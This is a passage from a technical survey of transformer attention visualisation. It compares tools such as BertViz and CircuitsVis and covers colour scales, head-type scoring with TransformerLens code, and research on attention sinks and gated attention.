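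*AttViz* (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) is simpler and plots only each token's attention weight on itself, the diagonal of the attention grid. This leaves one number per head and token, so the tool can colour the text directly and plot the mean, maximum, minimum or entropy across heads. It also shows the classifier's probability for each label beside the text. For a BERT model trained to sort BBC news segments by topic, words such as "trillion" and "uk" had high values in a business story.

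A plot of the diagonal leaves out most of the attention pattern. In the "John Smith" example, AttViz would draw 0.1 for "Smith" and omit the 0.7 and 0.2. Škrlj and colleagues acknowledge that some heads may handle relations between tokens and refer readers to BertViz for those. The diagonal is an even worse summary for models that read left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value is always 1. The second can attend to two tokens and the third to three, so a head that spread its attention evenly would produce a falling curve that looked like declining importance. Škrlj and colleagues also noticed emphasis on the first token in their BERT results. BERT reads in both directions, so a left-to-right mask cannot explain that emphasis, and they suggest that it comes from pretraining or from first words that carry a lot of meaning.

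### Which tools still work

Several of these projects are no longer developed. Google Brain deprecated Tensor2Tensor in favour of Trax, another Google library, which has itself been read-only since 31 October 2025. Of the tools in the table, BertViz and CircuitsVis are the practical choices for new work.

| Tool | Purpose | Supported models | Input | State of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor2Tensor visualiser | Lines for the heads of one layer | Tensor2Tensor transformers with an input and an output stack | Token lists and attention arrays | Archived; last push June 2023 |
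| BertViz, head and model views | Lines for one layer, or thumbnails of all heads | Most Hugging Face models; others with weights in the same format | One array per layer, token list | Version 1.4.1 is the latest release as of June 2026; a push in January 2026 |
| BertViz, neuron view | Query and key entries | Modified BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa | Model and text | Part of BertViz |
| PySvelte AttentionMulti | Heatmaps for several heads | Any model with available weights | Attention array and tokens | Archived December 2021; unsupported |
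| CircuitsVis | Heatmaps with hover | Any model with available weights | Array of head × destination × source, token list | No archive notice in June 2026; a push in December 2024 |
| Dodrio | Heads coloured by grammar or meaning | BERT and DistilBERT in the paper | Weights, word scores and grammatical links | Open source; paper from 2021 |
| AttViz | Each token's attention to itself | Hugging Face text classifiers | JSON file from the tool's scripts | Open source; paper from 2020 |
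| exBERT | Lines plus corpus search | BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa, ALBERT and smaller variants | Typed sentence and a labelled corpus | No archive notice in May 2026 |

CircuitsVis and the two main BertViz views only draw arrays, so even an old release can plot a newer model if another library extracts the attention weights. The BertViz neuron view depends on model code that someone has to modify for each new architecture. For Dodrio, AttViz and exBERT, it is worth checking the date of the latest commit and trying the supplied example before preparing any data.

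### Colour scales

A heatmap shows each attention weight as a shade. On a fixed scale, 0 is always white and 1 is always the darkest colour, so the same shade means the same weight in every head. A per-head scale stretches the colours to fit each head's values, which brings out faint patterns but makes heads impossible to compare by eye.

Suppose a second head at "Smith" is almost indifferent, with weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The table gives the depth of colour for both heads, where 100 is the darkest:

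| Scale | First head: start, John, Smith | Second head: start, John, Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0 to 1 | 70, 20, 10 | 36, 33, 31 |
| Per head, 0 to largest | 100, 29, 14 | 100, 92, 86 |
| Per head, smallest to largest | 100, 17, 0 | 100, 40, 0 |

On the last scale, both heads seem to attend strongly to the start token and hardly at all to "Smith", although the second head gives the two tokens nearly equal weight. Matplotlib, Python's standard plotting library, uses this scale by default.

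With a full grid from a causal model the default usually does no harm. The cells above the diagonal are 0 and the first token's attention to itself is 1, so every head already spans the whole range. (The learned bias in gpt-oss breaks this rule, because some of the first token's attention goes to the bias.) The trouble starts when someone plots a single row, crops the grid or removes the first token. Setting the limits by hand avoids it:

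```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

plt.imshow(out.attentions[5][0, 3], cmap="Blues", vmin=0, vmax=1)
```

This draws head 3 of layer 5, counting from zero. A palette from white to one dark colour suits attention weights, because they have no negative values. The general plotting function in the TransformerLens notebook uses a red and blue palette centred on zero, so attention weights would use only half of it.

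On the fixed scale, small weights all look white, even when together they make up most of a row. Ruiz (2025), in *Drilling Down into Multimodal Attention*, encountered this problem with PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about images. The model turns an image into 256 tokens, so even if half of a row's attention were spread evenly over the image, each image token would get only about 0.002. The image region looked almost empty on the fixed scale, yet the model correctly answered that a frisbee was purple. Ruiz added a contrast slider to a modified copy of CircuitsVis, and raising the contrast showed that the beginning-of-text token attended to many image tokens at once.

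Plotting the square roots of the weights, with the same limits for every head, also keeps small weights visible. A weight of 0.01 then gets 10% of the full colour and a weight of 0.7 gets 84%. The shades are no longer proportional to the weights, so the colour bar should be labelled with the original values. For questions about a group of tokens, it is better to add up their weights, as Ruiz did next. Ruiz divided the input into the image, the beginning-of-text token and the remaining text, which gave a three-by-three table for each layer. Averages over 1,000 image-question pairs were close to the values for the first example.

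### Thresholds and the first token

Line drawings get crowded, so some tools let the user hide lines with low weights. Dodrio can draw only the weights above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.15 would remove the line from "Smith" to itself and keep the other two.

The same threshold is stricter at later positions, where attention is spread over more tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token 0.1 at the tenth position and 0.002 at the five-hundredth. A threshold of 0.05 hides a weight of 0.02 at both positions, although that weight is a fifth of the even share at the tenth and ten times the even share at the five-hundredth. Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens its destination can attend to corrects for this. An even share then becomes 1, and a threshold of, say, 5 keeps links with at least five times the even share. The scaled weights can be well above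 1, so they need their own colour scale.

People also often hide the first token, since its column can dominate a map. exBERT has a switch that hides attention to BERT's special opening and separator tokens for the same reason. Rescaling the remaining weights can then be misleading. If "Smith" gives 0.7 to the start token, 0.2 to "John" and 0.1 to itself, hiding the first column leaves 0.2 and 0.1, which still shows that these two words receive little of the attention. Rescaling the row to sum to 1 turns them into 0.67 and 0.33, so the head appears to attend strongly to "John". In an extreme case, weights of 0.999 on the start token and 0.0007 and 0.0003 on the other two would become 0.7 and 0.3, an apparently strong pattern made from a thousandth of the attention. It is therefore safer to leave the weights unscaled and print the hidden share beside each row.

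Hiding a column in the plot is also different from leaving the start token out of the input, which changes the weights themselves.

Attention to a special token can also serve a purpose. In the middle layers of PaliGemma 2, most text tokens attended to the beginning-of-text token, which had been attending to the image. Ruiz proposed that this token collects visual information and passes it on to the rest of the text. No intervention has tested this, but a plot that omitted the token's column would have hidden the pattern that prompted the idea.

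### Averaging heads

Averaging the heads of a layer reduces twelve grids to one, which is convenient for a figure. It also hides specialised heads. Suppose that at "Smith" eleven heads of a layer mostly read the start token, and the twelfth reads "John":

| | start | John | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of eleven heads | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The specialised head | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
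| Largest of all twelve | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The mean for "John" is (11 × 0.02 + 0.90) / 12, or about 0.09, barely above the 0.08 for "Smith", which no head attends to much. The averaged row doesn't show that one head gave "John" 90% of its attention, and twelve identical heads with weights of 0.83, 0.09 and 0.08 would produce the same row. Averaging over every head in GPT-2 Small makes the specialised head even harder to detect. If the other 143 heads all gave "John" 0.02, its mean would be 0.026, compared with 0.020 if the specialised head did the same.

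Plotting the largest weight across heads instead of the mean makes "John" visible again. The row no longer sums to 1, and the plot should also record which head supplied each maximum, since the maxima for "start" and "John" come from different heads. With many heads, though, most cells may have a large weight in at least one head, so the plot would show large values in most cells. The thumbnails in BertViz's model view avoid this problem by showing each head separately.

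An average across heads shows only how much of a layer's total attention a token receives. exBERT's option to add up chosen heads is more useful when there is a reason to group them, as with the two heads that together found direct objects. Both methods weight the included heads equally, even though one head may write a large vector to the residual stream and another almost nothing.

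## Recognising head types from their attention patterns

Attention heatmaps work best for heads that attend according to a simple rule, because the rule appears as a recognisable shape. A head that attends to the token a fixed distance back produces a diagonal line, since the dark cell moves one column to the right with each row down. A head that always attends to the same token produces a vertical stripe.

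| Head type | Where it reads | Heatmap | Line view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-token | The same position | Main diagonal | Horizontal lines |
| Previous-token | One token back | Diagonal just below the main one | Parallel lines with a slight slope |
| Duplicate-token | An earlier copy of the current token | Scattered dark cells where words recur | Lines joining identical words |
| Induction | The token after an earlier copy | Scattered dark cells, one column to the right of a duplicate | Lines from a repeated word to its earlier successor |
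| Delimiter | Punctuation or special tokens | Vertical stripes | Lines converging on a few tokens |
| First-token | The start of the text | Dark first column | A triangle |

Vig and Belinkov (*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, 2019) identified the horizontal lines and triangles in BertViz thumbnails of GPT-2. Vertical stripes were especially common in BERT, and the survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) lists them as a standard pattern in that model.

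Induction heads depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In "John Smith left. John", the previous-token head copies information about "John" into the position of "Smith". The key at "Smith" then encodes that "John" came before it, so the query from the second "John" matches that key. The induction head attends to "Smith" and makes it more likely as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) defines induction heads by two behaviours on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). A heatmap shows only where a head attends, so it can show prefix matching but not copying.

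### From a guess to a score

One prompt can suggest a head's type but cannot confirm it. A head that attends from the second "John" to "Smith" may be an induction head, but it may instead attend to surnames, or to whatever token is three positions back. Researchers can test these explanations by writing each as a rule that picks one cell in each row of the attention pattern, choosing a text on which the rules pick different cells, and averaging the attention weights in the cells each rule picks. Scoring every head in the model this way shows whether the original head's score is unusual and often reveals others like it.

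A random sequence that occurs twice separates the main types. Here the sequence is "lamp seven blue", after a start token, and the letters mark the cells for previous-token (P), duplicate-token (D) and induction (I) heads:

```
                              source token
destination   start  lamp  seven  blue  lamp  seven  blue
start           ·
lamp            P     ·
seven           ·     P      ·
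blue            ·     ·      P     ·
lamp            ·     D      I     P     ·
seven           ·     ·      D     I     P     ·
blue            ·     ·      ·     D     I     P      ·
```

With a sequence of $n$ tokens, the duplicate cells lie $n$ places back and the induction cells $n-1$ places back, so both form diagonals. If the start token is position 0, the second copy runs from position $n+1$ to $2n$, and the scores are

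$$\text{previous} = \frac{1}{2n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-1}, \qquad \text{induction} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

The duplicate-token score is the same as the induction score with $A_{i,\,i-n}$ in place of $A_{i,\,i-n+1}$. Suppose a head has these weights in the second copy:

| Destination | start | lamp | seven | blue | lamp | seven | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
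| lamp | 0.15 | 0.02 | **0.80** | 0.02 | 0.01 | | |
| seven | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
| blue | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.70** | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The head's induction score is (0.80 + 0.90 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.80, and its duplicate-token score is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.03) / 3, or about 0.02. In the first copy nothing has repeated yet, so the head would probably put most of its attention on the start token. For the first "lamp", the start token is also the previous token. The previous-token sum excludes that cell by beginning at position 2, because otherwise an attention sink could be mistaken for a previous-token head on a short text.

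In TransformerLens, the following code scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
n = 50
half = torch.randint(1000, 10000, (10, n))
start = torch.full((10, 1), model.tokenizer.bos_token_id)
tokens = torch.cat([start, half, half], dim=1)
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(
    tokens, names_filter=lambda name: name.endswith("pattern"))

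def score(back, first_row):
    rows = []
    for layer in range(model.cfg.n_layers):
        cells = cache["pattern", layer].diagonal(offset=-back, dim1=-2, dim2=-1)
        rows.append(cells[..., first_row - back:].mean(dim=(0, -1)))
    return torch.stack(rows)               # layers × heads

previous = score(1, 2)
induction = score(n - 1, n + 1)
duplicate = score(n, n + 1)
```

The last step is to look at the highest-scoring heads. The TransformerLens notebook plots the attention of head 5 in layer 5, which has a very high induction score, on a sequence of 20 random tokens followed by their repeat. The diagonal is plainly visible 19 places back.

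*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives scores for GPT-2 Small, averaged over 128 sequences of 100 random tokens and their repeats. The six highest of each type are below (L4H11 is head 11 of layer 4, counting from zero):

| Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| L4H11, 0.988 | L0H5, 0.703 | L5H1, 0.936 |
| L3H7, 0.533 | L3H0, 0.660 | L5H5, 0.927 |
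| L6H8, 0.490 | L0H1, 0.133 | L6H9, 0.925 |
| L2H2, 0.485 | L7H1, 0.045 | L7H10, 0.914 |
| L5H6, 0.422 | L5H10, 0.042 | L7H2, 0.849 |
| L3H2, 0.408 | L7H2, 0.039 | L10H1, 0.474 |

The number of heads of each type depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 gives five induction heads, while 0.3, the value in mlxterp's example, gives at least ten. In the much larger Llama-3-8B, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) instead requires at least 30 times the weight that an even spread would give, so the weight required for a single target cell falls from about 0.15 in a 200-token text to 0.03 in a 1,000-token text.

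Papers also use the same name for different scores. The "induction score" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) averages the weight on the earlier copy itself, which is the duplicate-token cell. Only 2–6% of heads pass on that measure, whereas 100 of the 1,088 heads across the paper's models show the usual induction pattern. The head in the worked example would score 0.02 on one definition and 0.80 on the other, so it helps to check which cells each score uses before comparing numbers.

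### Random tokens or natural text

Random tokens make a clean test because only the repetition helps to predict them, so a head cannot score well by following grammar or using words that often occur together. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) lists avoiding such ordinary token statistics as one reason for using random tokens. Repetition also puts the target cells at a known distance, so nobody has to label the text.

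Natural text, by contrast, contains little exact repetition, so induction heads can look unimportant in it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 Small by how far they depart from their average behaviour. On natural text, the induction heads ranked in the bottom third. On repeated text, L5H1, L7H2, L7H10 and L6H9 rose more than any other heads, and all four are among the top five in the induction column above.

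A head can score high on random tokens without mainly performing induction. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) attributes less than 2% of attention in ordinary prose to the classic single-token form. Longer matches attract more attention, and a token that follows a two-word match gets more than twice as much as one that follows a one-word match. The random test consists mostly of long matches, since by the twentieth token of the second copy the previous nineteen have also matched. The test therefore probably overstates how strongly a head responds when a single word recurs.

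Tests on random tokens also miss heads that depend on real words. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Head 10 of layer 0 attends from the second "John" to the first, but it did not stand out in their duplicate-token test on random tokens. They found that in web text it mostly attends to the current token, but attends to an earlier copy when the token is a repeated name.

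In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified what they call concept induction heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, ordinary induction heads attend to "window", the next token, while concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the meaning of the whole word is more likely to be stored. A next-token score measured on random tokens is likely to miss concept heads, because random tokens do not form words. The top heads of the two kinds overlapped little. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the concept heads with averages, Llama-2-7b became worse at translating words but could still copy nonsense. Doing the same to the ordinary induction heads had the opposite effect.

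It is best to test a head on both repeated random tokens and natural text. The random tokens can establish that the head follows the induction rule, and the natural text can show how often the rule matters and what else the head does.

### What the 2019 studies found

Two studies from 2019 were among the first to measure these patterns over many texts. Vig and Belinkov ran GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia sentences and used 10,000 of them for their statistics. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and for some heads the figure was over 97%. Vig and Belinkov called this null attention and excluded it from the rest of their analysis.

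They then measured how much each head's pattern changed from one sentence to another, on a scale from 0 to 1. A head whose attention depends only on position would score 0. The lowest score, 0.004, belonged to head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11), the head with the previous-token score of 0.988. It also had the best match with grammar, as 42% of its attention connected words with a direct grammatical link. But 42% of neighbouring words in the corpus have such a link, so position alone explains the match.

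Vig and Belinkov also noted that L5H1, now the top induction head in the table, concentrated on words in repeated phrases. This was two years before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads. L5H1's average reading distance, 14.2 tokens, was the longest in the model. For each head, Vig and Belinkov looked up the sentences in which its largest attention weight was highest. One head attended from acronyms back to the words they stand for, and another from a comma to the place name before it. Most heads, however, responded to several kinds of pattern.

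*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five did the same for the next token. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP], a special token that marks the end of a passage. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, [SEP] would have received about 1/64 of it.

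Clark and colleagues suspected that attending to [SEP] was a way for a head to do nothing. In one head that linked direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. They also calculated how much small changes in each attention weight would affect BERT's loss. From layer 5 onwards, changes in attention to [SEP] would barely affect it, which supports their explanation.

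For grammar, they took the word that received the most attention from each word as the head's guess, and compared its accuracy with always guessing a word at the best fixed distance:

| Grammatical link | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All links | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The baseline addresses the problem L4H11 illustrates, that attention based on distance can look like attention based on grammar. The heads for determiners and direct objects must be using more than distance, but the 70.4% score for noun modifiers is not evidence that the head tracks grammar. No single head did well across grammatical relations as a whole.

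### Finding patterns without naming them first

Scores like these detect only the shapes that someone thought to look for. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, instead trained an image model on the heatmaps. They had the 3B, 7B and 15B versions of StarCoder2, a family of open code models, fill in missing spans of 3 to 10 tokens in Java files that were not in the models' training data. Each input was 256 tokens long, so each heatmap was a 256-by-256 image. They collected 72 million heatmaps, all from correct completions.

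Their model, AP-MAE, is a masked autoencoder. It divides the image into patches of 32 by 32 cells, hides half of them, and learns to reconstruct the hidden patches from the rest. AP-MAE reproduced the main lines and blocks only after they took logarithms of the attention weights, because a few tokens receive most of the attention. A version trained on one StarCoder2 model did nearly as well on the others, with errors often within one standard deviation of those on the model it was trained on. Training took less than 100 GPU hours.

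The trained encoder turns each pattern into a list of 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues used these lists to cluster the patterns from every head, across ten kinds of code completion and a control input of random tokens. Many clusters showed familiar diagonals and vertical stripes. Others contained square blocks that the researchers had not seen described before, and these blocks did not appear with the random tokens. The researchers suggest that the blocks may be a sign of meaningful computation.

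They also compare one cluster, with bands parallel to the main diagonal, to induction heads. That label is doubtful because attention in the cluster is strongest on the last few tokens, and a very similar pattern appeared on the random tokens, which had no repeated sequence to match. Attention based on position would explain both facts better. Measuring an induction score on repeated tokens could settle the question.

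The next step was to use the clusters to predict whether a completion was correct. For each kind of completion, a classifier received only the cluster of each head (1,920 heads in the 15B model). Half the examples were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifiers were right 55–60% of the time for variable names, strings and true-or-false values. Their best result was just over 70%, for line endings in the 15B model. Attention patterns thus carry some information about errors, but too little to rely on for most tasks.

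Finally, Katzy and colleagues set the outputs of the heads that mattered most to the classifier to zero. On 2,000 line-ending completions, half of them originally wrong, this produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers, or 13.6%. Removing a few hundred heads usually made every answer wrong. Gains came from removing heads whose patterns predicted a correct answer as well as heads whose patterns predicted a wrong one. A head whose pattern predicts a correct answer therefore does not necessarily help produce it. They present the method as a way to choose heads for closer study, and they tested it only on Java at one input length.

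### Same shape, different output

Heads with the same attention pattern can write different things, as Wang and colleagues found in the "Mary and John" sentences. At the final "to", three heads that they named name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

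L10H7 also has an induction score of 0.367 on repeated random tokens, the tenth highest in GPT-2 Small. Its heatmap shows the induction diagonal, and a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would label it an induction head. But Wang and colleagues found that on such sequences the negative name movers, which include L10H7, suppress the token that comes next, so L10H7 does not meet the copying requirement in Olsson and colleagues' definition.

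## Correcting for what the attended tokens carry

A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, and these vectors differ in length as well as direction. A large weight on a very short vector therefore adds little to the residual stream. Suppose that, after the output matrix, the vectors for the three tokens in the "John Smith" example have lengths 1, 7 and 8:

| Source token | Weight | Length of vector | Weight × length |
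|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| John | 0.2 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Smith | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |

The start token has by far the largest weight, but it adds the shortest vector. "John" adds the longest vector, twice as long as the start token's.

A token with an unremarkable weight can also be the one that matters. The blog post *Attention weight is not information flow* (2026) describes a small transformer that looks up one cell of a memory by its address. Flipping any other cell changed the output only about 0.5% of the time, so the model was reading the right cell. But for most addresses, the final query's attention barely concentrated on that cell. The post attributes this to the value projection, which can suppress what the head reads from the other cells.

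### Value-weighted and output-weighted patterns

There are two common ways to include length. A value-weighted pattern multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector, and an output-weighted pattern multiplies it by the length after the output matrix:

$$\text{value-weighted}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert, \qquad \text{output-weighted}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert.$$

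The last column of the table is an output-weighted row. This is usually the better choice, because the output matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others. For example, if an output matrix doubles the first entry and halves the second, the value vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4) go from lengths 3 and 4 to lengths 6 and 2, so the shorter vector becomes the longer one. Value lengths are also partly arbitrary. Doubling one entry of every value vector and halving the matching column of the output matrix changes the value-weighted pattern but not the model's behaviour.

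AMICI, a library for studying interactions between cells in biological tissue, offers both patterns in code adapted from CircuitsVis, and calls the second one "info-weighted". With the model and cache from the CircuitsVis example, the calculation for a language model is:

```python
import torch

layer = 5
pattern = cache["pattern", layer]        # head × destination × source
v = cache["v", layer]                    # source × head × entry
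written = torch.einsum("shd,hdm->shm", v, model.W_O[layer])

value_weighted = pattern * v.norm(dim=-1).T[:, None, :]
output_weighted = pattern * written.norm(dim=-1).T[:, None, :]
```

After this correction, the rows no longer sum to 1 and single entries can exceed 1, so a heatmap's colour scale needs a new upper limit. Vector lengths can also differ between libraries. By default, TransformerLens moves GPT-2's value biases (constants added to every value vector) into one bias for the whole layer. The model's output stays the same because each row of the original attention weights sums to 1, but the individual vectors change.

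### What the correction changes in BERT

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) introduced the output-weighted measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, calling it norm-based analysis. They ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences from Clark and colleagues' study and compared the two measures in all 144 heads. Within a head, the length of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22% around its average. In the head with the most variation, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

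The correction made the most difference for special tokens and punctuation, which received much of the attention in Clark and colleagues' results but generally had short weighted vectors. For [SEP], the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads tended to give it more weight where its vector was shorter. The correlation was −0.34 for BERT's opening token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that heads attend to [SEP] as a way of doing nothing. It also explains why small changes in that attention barely affected BERT's loss.

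Common words also had shorter vectors. Across the vocabulary, the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of common words through the values, which an attention map cannot show.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested the measure on a task with known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match each English word to a German one. The error rate compares these matches with human annotations, and lower is better:

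| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, best layer | 29.8% |
| Output-weighted, best layer | 25.0% |
| fast_align, a standard alignment program | 28.4% |
| GIZA++, another alignment program | 21.0% |

The weights were often largest on the end-of-sentence marker, whose vector was short, and the correction removed some of these errors. The gain was moderate, and the choice of layer mattered much more, since the average error over all layers was 68.5% for the weights and 60.4% with the correction. Matching human alignments is also only indirect evidence about what the translation model uses.

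### Why models form attention sinks

[SEP] in BERT and the first token in GPT-2 are attention sinks, a term that Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2023. Sinks are more prominent in later models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token on a typical prompt. They also found that heads with an average weight above 0.8 on that token made up 46% of all heads in the 8B version of Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

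The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it needs a token it can attend to with little effect when nothing else is useful. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head makes a large update in the first case and almost none in the second.

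The first token is a convenient place for this because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself, so its vector never depends on the rest of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that in Llama 3 8B the first token has a very long residual-stream vector but unusually short keys and values. Its attention scores are still high because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which more than makes up for the keys being short.

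*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how such a key arises. A few early feed-forward blocks write extremely large numbers, called massive activations, into a few entries of the token's residual stream. The normalisation before each attention block then shrinks the other entries, which leaves nearly the same vector whatever the prompt. The token's key is therefore nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that match it.

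An experiment by Gu and colleagues fits this account. They gave models input made of one repeated token, which makes the residual stream identical at every position, so every copy has the massive activations. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3 on ordinary text, but none did on the repeated-token input.

But other models form attention sinks in other ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies several components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and notes that, for each component, some models lack it and still form sinks.

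Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also help by limiting how much tokens mix. Each attention layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the positions can become too similar to tell apart. Heads that attend mostly to a sink slow this down. If so, models trained on longer texts should need stronger sinks. To test this, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, with the same total amount of data. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became common as the texts got longer.

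Their other experiment is less convincing. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the start token. But removing that token can break a model that always saw it in training. In one of their small models, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread could come partly from running the model far outside its normal conditions.

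A sink can be important even though it contributes little directly. If the head at "Smith" could not attend to the start token, the softmax would raise the other two weights from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.67 and 0.33. The output-weighted values for "John" and "Smith" would rise from 1.4 and 0.8 to 4.7 and 2.7. The start token's main role in this head is to keep those two vectors small, and neither kind of pattern shows this.

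Sinks can also occur away from the start of a text. According to *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), the sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 are language tags and punctuation, wherever they occur. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in diffusion models, which generate text by repeatedly refining it, sinks move, appear and vanish between steps. Hiding the first column of an attention map would miss both kinds of sink.

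### Removing sinks

If attention sinks exist because a head has no other way to do nothing, they should disappear when the head is given another way. One way is to add a learned sink term to the softmax, as gpt-oss does. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, studied a different one, which puts a gate on each head's output. The model computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the residual stream at the destination token, then multiplies the head's weighted sum of values by them. When these numbers are near 0, the head contributes almost nothing.

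They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates and measured the average attention to the first token:

| Gate | Attention to first token | Average largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On the output, one number per entry | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
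| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The last row is the most informative. A gate that can only halve the output leaves the sink almost untouched, as the do-nothing explanation predicts. To reduce the sink, the gate also has to be separate for each head and depend on the destination token. A gate on the value vectors depends on the source token, so it cannot block a token for one destination and let it through for another. Gating the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left much of the sink, so sinks do not require massive activations.

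The best gate also improved the model's predictions slightly, and it helped on texts much longer than those used in training. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens and a model of 15 billion parameters, and that systems now in use differ in architecture and text length.

Gu and colleagues removed the constraint that attention weights sum to one by using sigmoid attention without normalisation. Attention sinks did not form in their models of up to 1 billion parameters.

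When a model has another way to make a head contribute nothing, the first token's value vector no longer needs to be short. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) compares the length of this vector with the length of later tokens' value vectors in models of 124 million parameters. The ratio was 0.42 in an ordinary model and 0.99 in one with a learned sink term, where attention to the first token fell from 6.0% to 0.5%. With one type of gate, the first token still received 7.1% of attention, but its value vector was not shortened because the gate blocked it afterwards. An output-weighted pattern calculated without the gate would greatly overstate what those heads copy from the first token.

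For gated models, the pattern therefore has to include the gate:

$$A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O\,(g_i \odot v_j) \rVert,$$

where $g_i$ is the gate at the destination and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If the head at "Smith" had a single gate of 0.05, the values 0.7, 1.4 and 0.8 would shrink to 0.035, 0.07 and 0.04. The attention map would look the same as before.

Some tokens that look like sinks do carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use "sink" for any position that many others attend to heavily, and distinguish two kinds. In the first, the token has a very short value vector and the head does nothing. In the second, called broadcast, the token has a value vector of normal length and the head copies it to many positions. Both appear as a dark column. The largest vision transformer they examined (a transformer that processes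 image patches instead of words) contained both kinds. The first appeared mostly in the early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and the second appeared deeper.

They then edited the value vectors directly. Setting the short ones to zero changed little, but replacing them with ordinary values disrupted the model's output. Removing the contribution of broadcast tokens did affect the output. Adding gates eliminated the do-nothing sinks and increased the number of broadcast sinks.

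Nobody has shown that the same division holds in language models, but the beginning-of-text token in PaliGemma 2 would be a broadcast token if Ruiz's proposal is right. Measuring the length of its value vector would be an easy first check, since a very short vector would count against the proposal.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

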